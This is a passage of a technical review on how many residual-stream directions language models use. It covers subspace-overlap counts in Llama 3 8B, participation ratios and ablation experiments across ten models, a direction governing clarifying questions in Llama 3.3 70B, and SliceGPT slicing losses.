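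For a short passage about the meaning of life, the count was 1,886 of 4,096 directions. When the restricted model generated text without a prompt, it stayed on the subject but produced sentences such as "I is the only way to be happy."

The number may partly result from the method. The passage has roughly 70 tokens, so 32 layers supply only about 2,300 vectors, which can't span more than 2,300 directions. A longer text might have needed more. Pooling the layers also matters, since SliceGPT found that principal directions differ between blocks. If 32 layers each used 59 directions with no overlap, the total would be 1,888.

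tailcalled then measured how much the subspaces of four texts overlapped. The other three were a description of relativity, a message congratulating a team and a list of French translations. If two texts use random subspaces that cover shares a and b of the space, their expected overlap is 4,096 × a × b. For two texts that each need 1,886 directions, that is 868. The measured overlaps matched this rule to within about 1%.

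Four texts are a very small sample, and the test can't detect a small core of shared directions. If two texts used the same 40 directions and the other 1,846 for each were random, the expected overlap would rise only from 868 to 880. The count also weights every direction equally, regardless of its energy.

A follow-up used 1,291 texts that the model generated without a prompt. Even the least-used direction had as much total overlap with the texts' subspaces as a direction that lies fully inside about half of them. The author took this as evidence that Llama 3 8B has no directions reserved for particular subjects. But most of the texts were mathematics exercises, so they covered few subjects. A direction that lies halfway inside every subspace would also have the same total overlap. The author fairly describes the work as "kind of a null result".

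### Dominant directions and the rest of the vector

A model may depend heavily on a few directions and still need the others. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) compares these few directions with the rest by splitting each residual vector into perpendicular parts. The first part lies along the unembedding vector of the model's predicted token. PCA on what is left, across a set of prompts, gives a small group of dominant directions and a second group with less variance. The remainder covers thousands of directions, each with little variance.

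Guda measured the size of these groups by the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Four directions with equal variance give 4. On short questions, ten instruction-tuned models had an average ratio of about 4 for the dominant group and 10.5 for the second. The ratios didn't grow with the embedding dimension, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. However, this set had only 14 different questions, each in 16 versions. With more varied story openings, the average for the dominant group was 13.6, so the number depends on how much the prompts differ.

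Guda then changed one part at a time at an early layer and measured the KL divergence of the next-token prediction.

| Change | Average KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Halve the remainder | 0.047 |
| Randomly rotate the dominant group | 0.052 |
| Scramble the remainder but keep its length | 2.8 |

Halving thousands of low-variance directions moved the output about as much as randomising about four dominant ones. This suggests that each dominant direction matters far more than a typical other one, but the two changes are hard to compare. Halving deletes no information, because later layers could recover the original values by doubling them. If the low-variance directions hold most of the vector's energy, normalisation also undoes much of the halving. Randomising the dominant directions rotated that part of the vector by about 102 degrees on average, but in the seven models without mixtures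 of experts, later layers brought it back to within two degrees of its original orientation by the second-last layer.

Scrambling the remainder did more than 50 times as much damage as either of the other changes. It shuffled the entries and flipped signs at random, which destroyed the pattern of values. But the remainder also contains most of the average vector across prompts, so some of the 2.8 nats of damage may come from changing constants that later layers depend on, as in zero ablation of massive activations.

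Guda also ran a test that preserves more of those constants, replacing the remainder at each generation step with its value from the step before. In all ten models, every continuation differed from the original by the second token. The remainder therefore appears to carry information that changes from token to token, though values from the wrong step can also disrupt later layers.

To limit repair, Guda rotated each group at about 70% of the model's depth and repeated the rotation at every generated token. Rotating 12 dominant directions changed the kind of response in 42.3% of cases, for example from continuing a story to giving writing advice. The figure was 8.8% for the second group and 6.5% for the main directions of the remainder, which mostly changed the content some tokens later. For 12 random directions it was 1.5%. That control is weak because 12 random directions out of 4,096 contain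 on average 0.3% of a vector's energy, so rotating them moves the vector much less.

### Random directions and the wording of an answer

Removing even one random direction can affect what a model writes. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied when Llama 3.3 70B asks a clarifying question instead of carrying out a mildly awkward request. He subtracted the average vector for requests that the model answered from the average for those that led to questions. He then compared removing the resulting direction at all 80 layers with removing a random direction. He fitted the direction on half of the 100 requests and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

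| Test half | Clarifying questions, intact model | Random direction removed | Fitted direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Removing the random direction changed the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses but hardly changed the number of clarifying questions. The text could change this often even if the direction carried little information, because the model always chose the most likely token, and a tiny change can reverse a near-tie and alter everything after it. A study would therefore exaggerate the damage if it counted changed responses and miss it if it counted clarifying questions.

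The two fitted directions came from different requests but had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so they probably reflect something general about this behaviour. Adding the direction instead of removing it also raised the share of clarifying questions, from 40% to 86% at the greatest strength.

The random control used only one direction for each half and didn't match the size of the change. The vectors at layer 40 had a median length of 12.1, so their component along a random direction in 8,192 dimensions would typically be only 12.1/√8,192, or 0.13. A stricter control would remove a direction that is unrelated to clarifying questions but along which the vectors have large components. The test is still good evidence that one direction carries much of this distinction, but other directions must contribute too, because between 5 and 9 clarifying questions remained in each half.

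### A few important directions or a long tail

These results are consistent with two explanations. The model may do its important computation in a small subspace and mostly not need the other directions. Or importance may fall off gradually across directions, with many directions each mattering a little.

A low participation ratio is consistent with both. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and 1,000 others have a variance of 0.1 each. The participation ratio is 200²/10,010, or about 4, even though the 1,000 small directions together hold half of the variance. Guda's dominant groups could therefore coexist with many small directions that together matter a great deal.

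Slicing gives a better test, because deleting the least energetic directions should not raise the prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of a model that uses only a small subspace. In LLaMA-2 7B, deleting the first tenth of the directions raises the loss by 0.07, the second tenth by a further 0.12 and the third by a further 0.20. In OPT 13B, the increases are smaller, at 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06, but neither model has a sharp boundary between directions it needs and directions it doesn't.

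Some of this loss may occur because the remaining weights were trained with values that have now been removed. After a short retraining on Alpaca, LLaMA-2 7B with 30% of its directions deleted went from 84% to 89% of its original score on the multiple-choice tests. Ashkboos and colleagues think that Alpaca's similarity to the tests helped.

The long tail describes general text prediction better, at least in LLaMA-2. A small subspace can still be enough for one decision, such as whether to ask a clarifying question. A model could make thousands of such decisions, each using only a few directions, that together fill most of the space. Repeating Jalal-Kamali's experiment for many unrelated behaviours would test this. If the fitted directions crowd into a small shared subspace, that would support the low-dimensional reading. A largely new direction for each added behaviour would support the long-tail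 reading.
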